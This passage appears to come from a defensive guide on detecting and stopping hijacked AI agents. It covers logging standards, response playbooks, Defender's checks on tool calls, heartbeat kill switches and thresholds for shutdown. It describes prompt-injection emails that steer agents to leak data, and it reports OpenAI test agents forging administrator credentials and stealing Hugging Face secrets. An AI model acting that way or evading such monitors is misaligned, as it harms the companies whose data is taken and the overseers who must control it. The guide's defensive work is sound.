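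An inventory can also shrink without anyone removing an agent. In a guide to changes due on 1 July 2026, Microsoft warned that its cloud security product would no longer discover agents running on other companies' clouds. To keep seeing them, customers had to set up a separate connection, which was still in preview. The insurer should therefore periodically compare the inventory with its own list of accounts and keys.

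### Logs that a SIEM can join

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operations. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives fixed names to details such as the agent, the model, the conversation and the type of operation (for example, calling an agent or running a tool). With shared names, the insurer could write one SIEM rule for agents from several makers.

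A log that follows these conventions can still be of little use in an investigation. The conventions require the agent's ID only where it applies, and the conversation ID only where one is available. Without these IDs, analysts using the SIEM may be unable to tell which of several hundred sessions opened the thirty records. Recording the text of messages is optional because it is likely to contain personal data. With that option off, the insurer would learn that the agent had used the mail tool, but not what was in the email or what the agent wrote. The insurer should switch the option on for this agent and restrict who can read the text.

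The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry lists them as "Development" and asks existing software to keep producing the older version by default, so two of the insurer's tools may use different names for the same field. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a vendor's blog post, reports no official release there as of 21 August. These sources do not measure how many companies use the conventions.

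The SIEM also has to compare the agent's records with those from mail servers, firewalls and login systems, which OpenTelemetry's agent conventions do not cover. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) provides a common format for all kinds of security events. Version 1.8.0, from March 2026, added fields for AI operations, including the model and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed. A development copy of the next version, lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, also lists attributes for agents and retrieval systems. The maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have started work on joining the two, but for now the insurer may have to translate one format into the other.

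OCSF has broad industry support. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports more than 1,280 contributors across 200 organisations, and VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* describes security vendors as converging on a shared format. However, the contributor count doesn't measure how many SOCs use the standard. The AWS article is by an executive who led the founding of OCSF and oversees the company's security products.

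AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026. The agency appears to have missed that date, since the Russian Federation's *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026) still referred to the text as a draft in late August. The insurer can use OCSF without the agency's approval, but a regulator may be slower to require it.

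### Playbooks that software can run

Once the SIEM has raised an alert, a playbook sets out the response. The Coalition for Secure AI's response framework, dated 27 October 2025, is a guide for teams that defend language models and agents. It includes six sample playbooks and recommends a standard format for writing them. It also covers types of incident, what to log, how to respond and who does what, and ends with case studies and typical system designs.

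CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a playbook format from the standards body OASIS. A CACAO playbook is a structured file that both people and software can read. Its steps can run a command, choose between branches, repeat while a condition holds, or run several actions at once. A command can be a script, an instruction to a human, or an order in OpenC2, a common language for controlling security products. The author can digitally sign the file so that a SOC can check that nobody has altered it.

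The insurer could use CACAO to exchange playbooks with other companies, and OpenC2 to send the same command to gateways from different makers. CACAO helps only if the insurer's SOAR platform can read the playbooks, and OpenC2 only if its gateways accept the commands. The Coalition gives no figures on how widely either standard is used. A company with one SOAR platform and one gateway may do just as well with those products' own formats.

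One sample playbook deals with prompt injection. Software first scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If it finds one, the playbook branches according to where the text came from:

- For a user's message, it suspends the session and asks a person to review it.
- For a retrieved document, it filters the document or checks it more strictly.
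- For the agent's own configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.

All three branches then alert the SOC and log the incident. It makes sense for their responses to differ, because an altered configuration can affect every session and one user's message usually cannot. But the document branch does nothing about a session that has already read the text. If the insurer's agent had accepted the instructions at 10:02, cleaning the document at 10:05 would not stop the agent from sending more messages.

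The sample also ends without checking that the agent is offline, so a failed command would leave the same entry in the incident log as a successful one. CACAO could add this check as a repeating step that tests whether the gateway refuses the agent, stops once it does, and calls a person after several failures. The SOC would probably have to rewrite the sample anyway before software could run it, because the sample uses a branching step type and a playbook type that are missing from the framework's own lists of CACAO terms.

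### Passing a stop on to other services

Someone who has copied the agent's token can bypass a block at the gateway, often until the token expires. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has published specifications that could shorten this period.

The Shared Signals Framework lets one system send security events to another as they happen. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about changes to a login session. If the insurer's identity provider ended the claims agent's session, it could immediately notify the payment system, which could then reject the agent's token before it expired. This works only if both companies' software supports the exchange and the payment system acts on the messages it receives.

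The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final versions of the two specifications on 16 September 2025. Suppliers tested their products against them at a conference the following month (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). Companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted the protocols (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*).

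These are large companies, but the list does not show how many payment systems or databases receive the events. Adoption by a supplier also does not mean that all its products respond automatically. Okta's kill switch for AI agents, for example, is still manual.

Products may also support different parts of a specification. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) sets out a common minimum for senders and receivers, but it is not yet final. In September 2026, the working group found that the profile needed changes and decided to restart both review periods, of 15 and 60 days (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). Final approval before December 2026 is therefore unlikely. Until the profile is approved, the insurer should ask each supplier which events its product accepts and test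 whether a revoked token stops working.

### Microsoft Defender and Copilot Studio

Microsoft sells a working version of part of this path. Before an agent built in Copilot Studio uses a tool, it sends the planned call to Defender, which replies with a decision to allow or block it. The request contains the user's message, recent conversation, earlier tool results and the exact values the agent would pass to the tool. Customers can connect another company's security service instead of Defender.

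Because the request contains all this, the service can compare what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. In an example from Microsoft's developer guide, a user asks the agent to email a customer. The planned message has the right recipient but also blind-copies an outside address, so the service blocks it. The request may also include the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool. A security service should give that explanation little weight, because a hijacked model can write a plausible one.

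Microsoft (2026) describes a case very close to the insurer's. A finance agent automatically processes every email sent to an invoice address. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's documents for sensitive information and email it out. Before the search runs, the agent sends the plan to Defender, which blocks the search, so the agent never retrieves the documents. The block appears in the agent's activity history, and Defender sends the SOC an informational alert.

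That alert deserves more attention than its label suggests, because the agent had already planned the attacker's search and could try something else in the same session. If the SOC's playbooks start only on high-severity alerts, nobody may look at the session. The insurer could add a rule to suspend any session after Defender blocks it and have an analyst read the email.

The alert can also fail to reach the SOC. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if a customer has not connected the Microsoft 365 connector, Defender still blocks suspicious actions but does not show the alerts in its portal. The blocking would make the agent safer, but the SOC would not know that anyone was attacking it.

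Defender may not check older agents. According to Microsoft's setup guide, it examines only agents whose model plans the steps, and skips "classic" agents, which follow conversation paths set by a developer. Microsoft's examples explain the design well but do not show how often Defender catches an attack, blocks a harmless action or fails to respond in time.

Product changes can also break the path. In its guide to the changes of 1 July 2026, Microsoft warned that existing Agent 365 rules would stop blocking on that day until administrators rewrote them in a new settings page. The older rules would also stop raising alerts and instead produce records that staff would have to search or build their own detections on, so a playbook triggered by one of those alerts would not start.

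The same guide is unclear about whether Copilot Studio agents keep real-time protection without an Agent 365 licence. It lists this protection among the features that customers lose, but later describes it as unchanged for customers who keep using the existing version. The insurer could check by sending its agent a harmless test email containing a forbidden instruction. The insurer should repeat the test after every licence change or major update, and trace the result through to the analyst's screen.

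### Failing open and failing closed

Defender has one second to answer. According to Microsoft's guide for developers, if no answer arrives in that time, the agent treats the action as allowed and uses the tool. This is called failing open, meaning the system carries on without its monitor, whereas a system that fails closed would stop.

Administrators may be able to change this. Microsoft's prerelease setup guide describes a setting for when the security service returns an error or responds too late. The agent continues by default, but an administrator can choose to block the query. However, according to a later note in the guide, the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second. The insurer should not rely on the setting until it has disconnected a test service and seen what its own agent does.

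Late answers add up on a busy agent. At one tool call every two seconds, the claims agent makes 43,200 calls a day. If one check in a thousand took too long, a system that fails open would let 43 calls a day run unchecked, while one that fails closed would probably block the same 43 harmless calls. A ten-minute outage of the security service would leave 300 calls either unchecked or blocked.

Failing closed is safer when an action is hard to reverse and a delay does little damage. Refunds and outgoing emails are examples, because a payment or a leaked record is hard to get back and most customers can wait ten minutes. The gateway can queue these requests and check them when the service returns. For an agent that directs ambulances, a ten-minute stop could be more dangerous than a few unchecked actions, so its operator would need a human or a simpler program ready to take over.

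The insurer could let customer lookups fail open, since the agent cannot send the data out while email is closed. But the agent may still have the records in its session when email returns, so the gateway should mark every session with unchecked lookups and review that session's first outgoing message more closely. If an outage lasted more than a few minutes, closing the lookups as well would be simpler.

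### Heartbeats

The SOC can also lose its connection to the gateway, so that an order to stop the agent never arrives. In a heartbeat design, the agent runs only while the gateway keeps receiving fresh permission from the SOC. The agent therefore stops if the SOC stops sending permission or the connection fails. Some trains have a similar pedal that applies the brakes if the driver releases it.

Suppose each permission lasts 50 seconds and a control service renews it every 15 seconds. The permission stays valid if two renewals in a row fail, but if a third fails, it expires and the gateway refuses every call. The agent therefore keeps running through any outage shorter than 30 seconds and stops during any outage of 45 seconds or more. If the SOC deliberately withholds permission, an agent that makes one call every two seconds can run for at most another 50 seconds and make 25 more calls.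 With a one-hour token and no heartbeat, it could make up to 1,800.

A shorter permission would stop the agent sooner, but brief network faults would cause more outages. The insurer can reduce this conflict by using an ordinary stop command, which takes effect within a second or two when the connection works, and relying on the heartbeat when it doesn't.

Renewal has to depend on a useful check, because a timer that sends permission every 15 seconds whatever happens shows only that the timer works. The control service could renew permission only if the SIEM has received the agent's latest log entries. The agent would then stop if its logging failed, rather than run unobserved. At night, when there are no claims to process, the gateway would need to send a short "no activity" record so that the control service did not mistake the lack of log entries for a fault.

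The agent must not be able to renew its own permission. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials with a stolen key, and they could have forged permissions the same way if they had found the key used for them. The control service should run under separate accounts, on a network that the claims agent cannot reach. The gateway should check the permission, because a hijacked agent could ignore the expiry if its own software did the checking.

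When the connection returns, the gateway has to distinguish between a permission that ended because of a network fault and one that was deliberately stopped. It can let the agent resume after a network fault once the missing log entries have arrived, but after a deliberate stop the agent should stay off until somebody approves a restart. If the gateway treated both cases alike, a routine network repair could restart a hijacked agent.

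A heartbeat, like any block at the gateway, doesn't stop scripts that are already running or payments that are already queued. It also stops every agent if the control service goes down. The insurer could run two copies of the service in different places and practise handling claims with both down.

### A playbook for the claims agent

The following playbook starts when the SIEM receives the record of the 10:04 message. It assumes that all logs include the session ID, that the agent's tokens expire after five minutes, and that the gateway can block emails and refunds separately. The times are suggested targets, which the insurer should adjust after a drill.

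| Step | Time allowed | Total time | Action | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match | 30 seconds | 0:30 | The SIEM joins the three signals by session ID and raises an alert | Match by agent and time instead |
| 2. Hold | 15 seconds | 0:45 | The SOAR platform tells the gateway to refuse all calls from the suspect session, and emails and refunds from every other session | Go to step 6 at once |
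| 3. Test the hold | 15 seconds | 1:00 | The platform tries a harmless email and a simulated refund under the agent's login; the gateway must refuse both | Go to step 6 at once |
| 4. Call an analyst | 5 minutes | 6:00 | The analyst on duty accepts the alert | Call the next person and keep the hold |
| 5. Assess | 10 minutes | 16:00 | The analyst reads the email, the thirty lookups and the message, and looks for other sessions that read the same text | Treat the alert as real |
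| 6. Stop the agent | 4 minutes | 20:00 | Staff block all its calls at the gateway, revoke its tokens and disable its records at the identity provider | Disconnect its machine from the network |
| 7. Confirm the stop | 6 minutes | 26:00 | Staff wait for old tokens to expire, then try one directly on the mail, database and payment systems | Block the agent's account in any system that accepts the token |
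| 8. Save evidence and clean up | 10 minutes | 36:00 | Staff copy the paused session, end it, and quarantine the email and all copies | Keep the session paused and call a specialist |
| 9. Switch to manual work | 10 minutes, during step 8 | 36:00 | The claims desk takes over new and waiting claims | Tell customers to expect a delay |
| 10. Hand over | 10 minutes | 46:00 | The analyst records each action and gives the case to the recovery team | The analyst keeps the case |

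Not every alert goes through all ten steps. If the analyst finds an innocent explanation at step 5, staff can release the hold in about two minutes, and the false alarm will have delayed emails and refunds for about 17 minutes. If only one session acted on the email, staff can skip steps 6, 7 and 9, clean up that session and release the hold after about 28 minutes. They should stop the whole agent if several sessions are involved or nobody can tell which text caused the behaviour.

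Software can place the hold in the first minute without a human decision because the hold is narrow and easy to undo. This gives the analyst time to read the evidence. The agent could still make about 22 more calls in the 45 seconds before the hold takes effect, and the message that set off the alert has already left the company. To stop that message, the insurer would need a check before sending, like Defender's, or a gateway rule that briefly holds the first message to any new address.

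The tests in steps 3 and 7 check for a refused request because an empty payment log doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. The agent may be waiting, or the log may have failed. A refusal from the gateway is evidence that the block works. For step 7, staff have to send the request directly to each system, because a test through the gateway would not show whether the system still accepts a copied token.

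Step 5 treats an unresolved alert as real, as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule does. The insurer allows only ten minutes, and a tired analyst may need longer to read thirty customer files. The hold already blocks the most harmful actions, so the insurer could extend the limit at night. If nobody answers at step 4 on a Sunday, refunds and replies will wait until someone does, so the insurer has to decide beforehand whether to pay for a second person on call.

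## How sure to be before stopping: costs, error rates and thresholds

The playbook for the claims agent lets software place a short hold on emails and refunds, but only staff can order a full stop. A full stop costs the insurer more, so it needs stronger evidence. The strength of evidence needed depends on what the stop costs, the losses it would prevent and how likely the alert is to be true.

### The threshold for stopping

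An alert has arrived, and the insurer must either stop the agent now or let it run. Four quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the alert is true.
- L is the loss still to come if the alert is true and the agent keeps running.
- e is the share of that loss that a stop would prevent.
- C is the cost of stopping.

If the agent keeps running, the insurer loses p × L on average. If staff stop it, the insurer pays C whether or not there is an attack. A real attack also still causes the part of the loss that the stop cannot prevent, which averages p × (1 − e) × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

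C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

Subtracting the unpreventable loss from both sides leaves C < p × e × L, so the insurer should stop the agent when

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose a full stop would cost the insurer $20,000, for a little more than two days of manual claims work. An attack would cost another $1 million if nobody intervened, and a stop would prevent 80% of that. The threshold for stopping is then $20,000 divided by $800,000, or 2.5%. If a full stop were the only option, an analyst who put the chance of an attack at 3% should order it, even though the alert would probably be false.

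L covers only future losses, so it would exclude the support cases that the Drift attacker had copied before Cloudflare learned of the breach. If a stop would cause more loss than it prevents, the threshold rises above 100%, and even complete certainty would not justify stopping. This is often true of switching off a model after a thief has copied its weights.

The formula assumes that a stop costs the same whether the alert is true or false, and it measures everything in dollars. It uses averages, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000. That is reasonable for a large insurer but not for a small one that a $1 million loss would bankrupt. The formula compares stopping only with doing nothing, and it assumes that the decision can't be delayed. It also assumes that the alert's error rates are fixed, although an attacker may be able to change them.

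The OpenAI alert of 27 June shows why the decision depends on more than p. Knowing that a test had caused the port sweep did little to establish L, the harm the agents could still do. Pausing one test for a day would probably have been a minor setback for OpenAI, so even a modest chance of serious harm would have justified the pause.

The comparison of costs comes from intrusion detection research. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues proposed that a system should respond to an attack only if the possible damage exceeds the cost of responding. They gave each kind of attack relative scores for damage and response cost. Taking full control of a machine from outside scored 100 for damage and 60 for response, so the system should act. A quick scan for weaknesses scored 2 for damage and 5 for response, so the system should only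 log it.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on recorded traffic from a simulated military network. The total cost of damage and responses was about 9% lower than when the system responded to every attack it detected. The model with the fewest errors did not have quite the lowest total cost, because some errors cost more than others. They caution that the results depend on the mix of attacks in their data.

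Their response rule does not include p. Once the system has labelled an event as an attack, it compares the two costs as if the label were certain. False alarms count only later, as a penalty in the total. This does little harm when most alerts are true, but for rare attacks most alerts may be false.

### How often an alert is true

Let the insurer's agent suffer one attack per 10,000 hours of operation. A detector raises an alert in 99% of the hours with an attack and in 1% of the hours without one. These figures are also invented, and they describe a very good detector. Over a million hours, the results would be:

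| | Hours | Hours with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 99 |
| No attack | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are true, so p is about 1%. Because that is below the 2.5% threshold, the insurer should not stop the whole agent on this alert alone.

Over a year, one agent running day and night would produce about 88 alerts, and on average fewer than one would be true. Stopping the agent at every alert would cost about $1.8 million and prevent about $700,000 in losses.

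People tend to overlook how rare attacks are and assume that an alert from a 99% accurate detector is 99% likely to be true, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that has the same three rates as the insurer's detector, so a positive result is also only about 1% likely to be true.

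Axelsson considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be true. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness far more than missed attacks do.

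The insurer would also gain more from reducing false alarms than from improving detection. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would leave p at about 1%, but cutting false alarms from 1% of hours to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%. Axelsson calls his base rates subjective and says he found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Based on studies of industrial plants, he thought most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false.

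It also matters whether a false alarm rate is measured per call or per hour. The claims agent makes one tool call every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, so a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% per call would raise 18 false alarms an hour. To keep false alarms to 1% of hours, the detector could raise one on only about one call in 180,000. The insurer should therefore ask a supplier which unit its quoted rate uses.

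### Why a partial stop needs less evidence

Blocking only refunds might cost the insurer $500 and prevent 60% of the loss. The threshold is then $500 divided by $600,000, or about 0.08%. The probability of a breach after a single alert is about 1%, well above this threshold, so the insurer should block refunds even though the alert is probably false. Doing so after each of the year's 88 alerts would cost about $44,000 and prevent about $520,000 in losses.

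Without an alert, the chance of an attack in a given hour is 0.01%. That is below the threshold, so the insurer has no reason to keep refunds blocked all the time.

The cheaper option also changes the case for a full stop. Compared with blocking refunds, a full stop costs another $19,500 and prevents another $200,000 of loss, so the extra step pays only if p exceeds 9.75%. At 5%, a full stop would save $20,000 on average after its own cost, but blocking refunds would save $29,500. The formula therefore gives a graduated response:

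| Chance that the alert is true | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.08% | Leave the agent running |
| From about 0.08% to 9.75% | Block refunds |
| Above 9.75% | Stop the agent |

These limits depend heavily on e, which varies with the attack. For a refund block, e is zero if the attacker wants customer records rather than money. The analyst therefore needs either some idea of what the attacker wants or a cheap step that covers both possibilities, such as the playbook's hold.

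*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes software called pH that gradually slows a program that behaves unusually, instead of stopping it at once. pH monitors the requests that each program makes to the operating system. If a program's recent requests differ from its usual pattern, pH delays the next ones, and the delay doubles with each unusual request among the last 128. In tests, one unusual request caused a delay of 0.08 seconds and four caused a delay of 0.64 seconds. A single false alarm was therefore barely noticeable, but a long run of unusual requests could bring a program almost to a halt.

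pH's delays stopped one of three test attacks by holding up the attacker's program for at least two hours. In the other two, the intruder still got in, though more slowly, and pH could keep the intruder out only by refusing certain requests outright. False alarms could also freeze a user's whole session when pH slowed the program that controls the screen.

The insurer could apply the same idea to refunds, delaying them by two minutes after one warning sign, four minutes after two and about 17 hours after ten. Most customers would not notice a delay of a few minutes. The delay would prevent a theft only if someone used the time to check the payment, and Somayaji and Forrest point out that delays give a system time for a more thorough analysis.

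### Adding a second detector

Adding a second detector can raise p much more than slightly improving the first. The insurer adds one that catches 90% of attacks and gives false alarms in 1% of hours. If the two detectors err independently, both raise an alert in about 89 of the 100 hours with an attack and about 100 of the 999,900 hours without one. When both raise an alert, p is 89 out of 189, or about 47%, which is well above 9.75% and justifies a full stop.

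The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 9,999. An alert from the first detector is 99 times as likely during an attack as at other times (99% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 99. An alert from the second multiplies them by 90. The resulting odds are 8,910 to 9,999, a probability of about 47%.

When only the first detector raises an alert, the lack of one from the second lowers p from about 1% to 0.1%. That is just above the threshold for blocking refunds, so a slightly more expensive block would no longer be worthwhile.

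Multiplying the odds is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent. They may not be, since a rush of claims after a storm, for example, could cause false alarms in both. The table shows how p changes as the overlap in false alarms grows, assuming that each detector's error rates stay the same and that the two still catch attacks independently.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False double alerts per million hours | Chance that a double alert is true | Cheapest response |
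|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% | Stop the agent |
| 5% | 500 | 15% | Stop the agent |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% | Block refunds |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% | Block refunds |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% | Block refunds |

An overlap of just over 8% is enough to make a full stop the wrong choice. In the last row, the second alert slightly lowers p, because the second detector repeats every false alarm but misses one attack in ten.

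Detectors that read the same text are likely to share some false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a layered defence raised a false alarm on about 1 in 18 legitimate retrievals. Most of these involved harmless text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation. A customer who forwards a repair firm's payment instructions could easily set off two text detectors at once. A text detector and a rule about newly added bank accounts are less likely to raise a false alarm together, so an alert from both is stronger evidence of a breach than alerts from two text detectors.

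The insurer can measure how often both detectors raise the same false alarm by running them on a year of old logs. The first detector should produce about 88 false alarms. If the detectors' errors are independent, the second should repeat about one of them. If it repeats eight or more, the insurer should not stop the whole agent just because both detectors raise an alert.

### Error rates in tests and in use

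Published tests suggest the insurer's 99% figure is optimistic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The share at a real company is probably far lower. The paper then tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after each session.

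One of these detectors ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts were true. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were hard cases. If the insurer used this detector and one session in 10,000 were hijacked, only about one alert in 2,500 (0.04%) would be true, which is too few for an alert to justify even a refund block.

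A detector's error rates can be very different in a new setting. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent sessions, and none did better than chance on another. The ranking of detectors also reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools from the training data. The insurer may therefore need to retest a detector if engineers give the agent new tools.

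Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found an even sharper contrast in detectors that screen incoming text. With false alarms set at 1% of harmless inputs, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where agents work with simulated tools. If these detection and false alarm rates applied per hour at the insurer, an alert would raise the chance of an attack from 0.01% to 0.9% at the BIPIA detection rate, and the insurer would block refunds. At the AgentDojo rate, the chance would rise only to 0.02%, and the insurer would do nothing.

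PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its high score on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs' detector, which did best on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs and shared no data with any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. So good detectors exist, but the insurer can't identify them from a score on somebody else's data.

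False alarms also add up over a task. At its normal setting, a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. Most tasks involve several tool outputs, so it would have interrupted 69.1% of harmless tasks.

Very low false alarm rates are hard to prove. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a detector that sets traps for hijacked agents, tested for false alarms in 485 harmless runs. Even if none had produced one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. It can collect these cheaply by having a detector watch the live agent for some months without letting it stop anything.

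### Waiting for more evidence

An analyst who is unsure can investigate further before deciding, but an attacker may use that time. The comparison should therefore include waiting as a third choice, along with the harm the delay could allow.

After a double alert, p is 47%. An analyst could find out for certain in ten minutes, but a real attack would cause $20,000 of damage in that time that an immediate stop would have prevented. Waiting therefore costs 47% of $20,000 on average, or about $9,400. It also has a 53% chance of avoiding an unnecessary $20,000 stop, which saves about $10,600 on average, so waiting is slightly better. If the attack caused $50,000 of damage in those ten minutes, waiting would cost about $23,600 on average, and the insurer should stop the agent at once.

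A partial stop can make waiting much cheaper. If blocking emails and refunds cut the damage during the ten minutes to $2,000, waiting would cost about $900 on average, plus the small cost of the block. These figures justify the playbook's sequence of an automatic hold and then an investigation.

An investigation can also be worthwhile when a full stop is not. After a single alert, p is only about 1%. But if the attack is real, an analyst who confirms it in ten minutes can still save the insurer about $760,000 after the cost of the stop. The expected saving is therefore about $7,500, far more than ten minutes of an analyst's time costs.

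All this assumes that the analyst reaches the right answer in ten minutes. An analyst who is still unsure after that time has allowed more damage and learned little, and may be tempted to wait another ten minutes. A deadline prevents this, and OpenAI's new 30-minute rule has that effect.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules based on waiting times as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

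Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, work out when a defender should act if evidence keeps arriving. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing the best time to act, such as when to sell a house if new offers may still come. In their model, a defender sees the number of alerts and login attempts in each time step and updates the probability that an intrusion is under way. The defender then either waits or takes the next defensive action. Waiting keeps the service available to customers but allows any intrusion to do more harm.

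The defender has three actions, taken in a fixed order: revoking user certificates, blocking suspicious internet addresses, and blocking all incoming traffic. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy sets a threshold of certainty for each action, and that no threshold is lower than the one before it. Blocking all incoming traffic, the most drastic action, therefore requires at least as much certainty as the other two. The proof's main condition is roughly that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion.

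The result supports the insurer's graduated response, but the model's thresholds would not transfer to the claims agent. In the model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting in each step. Steps lasted 30 seconds in the test network, so attacks begin after about 50 minutes on average, while the insurer expects one in 10,000 hours. The attackers also follow a fixed script. The most skilled of them produced alerts that mostly looked like normal activity, so the defender would learn little by waiting.

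Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) studies thresholds against an attacker who adapts to the defender. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis, restates the threshold result in a broader treatment of security response.

More recent papers use language models to plan the response, with a different goal. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), a model suggests several actions, and the system picks the one least likely to be a hallucination (a plausible but wrong suggestion). *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) and *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) likewise measure the cost of each action by the time it takes. *Hierarchical Agentic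 Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) keeps a separate estimate for each component, which could help a team decide whether to repair the agent's memory or its credentials first.

These planners assume an attack has already happened and try to restore the system quickly. Recovery time does not include the cost of stopping a healthy agent, so the insurer still needs a threshold for deciding whether a doubtful alert justifies a stop.

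### Losses that nobody can estimate

The formula needs values for p and L, but nobody has good estimates of either for rare, very large harms. The insurer may never have suffered a serious attack through its agent. The loss could be $1 million or, if every customer's records leaked, $100 million. Attacks could come once in 10,000 hours or once in a million hours.

These ranges are wide enough that an analyst could defend either decision by choosing suitable figures. If the loss is $100 million, the threshold for a full stop falls from 2.5% to 0.025%. If there is one attack in a million hours, p after a single alert falls from about 1% to about 0.01%. Of the four combinations, only the larger loss with the more frequent attacks justifies a full stop.

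Experience narrows the range slowly. To show that fewer than 0.08% of its alerts are true, the level below which even a refund block costs more than it saves, the insurer would have to investigate about 3,600 alerts and find no attack. One agent would take about 41 years to produce that many alerts. A hundred similar agents could produce them in about five months, so suppliers that see alerts from many customers are better placed to estimate p.

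Citing earlier work on risk analysis, Lee and colleagues warn that trying to put a number on every cost usually gives misleading results, and they recommend comparing relative sizes instead. But their own method shows why estimates are hard to avoid. If an organisation decides never to respond to scans, Lee and colleagues set the cost of responding above the damage from a scan, because the decision already implies that ranking.

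A fixed rule at the insurer would also imply an estimate of the loss that a stop prevents. Always stopping the agent after a single alert, with p at 1%, would make sense only if a stop prevented more than about $2 million of loss, because 1% of a smaller loss would be less than the $20,000 cost of stopping. Never stopping it, even after two independent alerts, would make sense only if a stop prevented less than about $42,000. Managers who cannot give an exact loss may still be able to say whether one of these figures is absurd.

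This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fixed rule avoids guesswork, but it does not make the guesses accurate. Anyone who sets L high enough can also justify a shutdown on any alert. A fair comparison would give equal attention to the worst results of a shutdown, such as an ambulance service losing its dispatch system, and include them in C.

Fixed rules are still useful because staff can follow them within seconds and a manager who wants the agent back has less room to argue. The insurer can keep these advantages by making the estimates in advance and turning them into a rule, such as blocking refunds on one alert and stopping the agent on two alerts of different kinds. If the insurer records the estimates beside the rule, staff will know to revise the rule when an estimate changes. For instance, raising the agent's refund limit from $500 to $5,000 would increase L and lower every threshold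 that depends on L.

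## Who may order the stop: software, staff, suppliers and the law

A threshold for stopping the claims agent helps only if a person or program has the authority to act on it when an alert arrives. Under the insurer's playbook, software can order a short hold, but only staff can order a full stop. Security companies disagree about how much more authority software should have, and US lawmakers are debating whether the government should also be able to order a stop.

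### The argument for automatic stops

The case for letting software stop an agent without asking anyone has three premises:

1. Attacks move faster than people can respond.
2. Detection is accurate enough to act on without a human check.
3. A mistaken stop is cheap and easy to reverse.

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report supports the first premise. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, the agents uploaded a specially prepared file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server had returned some of its secret settings, and by 05:04 the credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. The agents had moved almost as fast on 26 June, when they gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service at 20:15 and created their first administrator account 13 minutes later. A responder who took 15 minutes to answer a page would have had an extra account to find and delete.

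These timings come from one incident, in which OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards, so they are not an average for attacks on companies. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, also expects AI-driven attacks to come faster. He told IT Brew that existing defences still work but must cope with "higher velocity". The article gives no measurements.

The same timeline also contains the best evidence against the first premise. OpenAI's first alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff therefore had enough time to respond but let the test continue.

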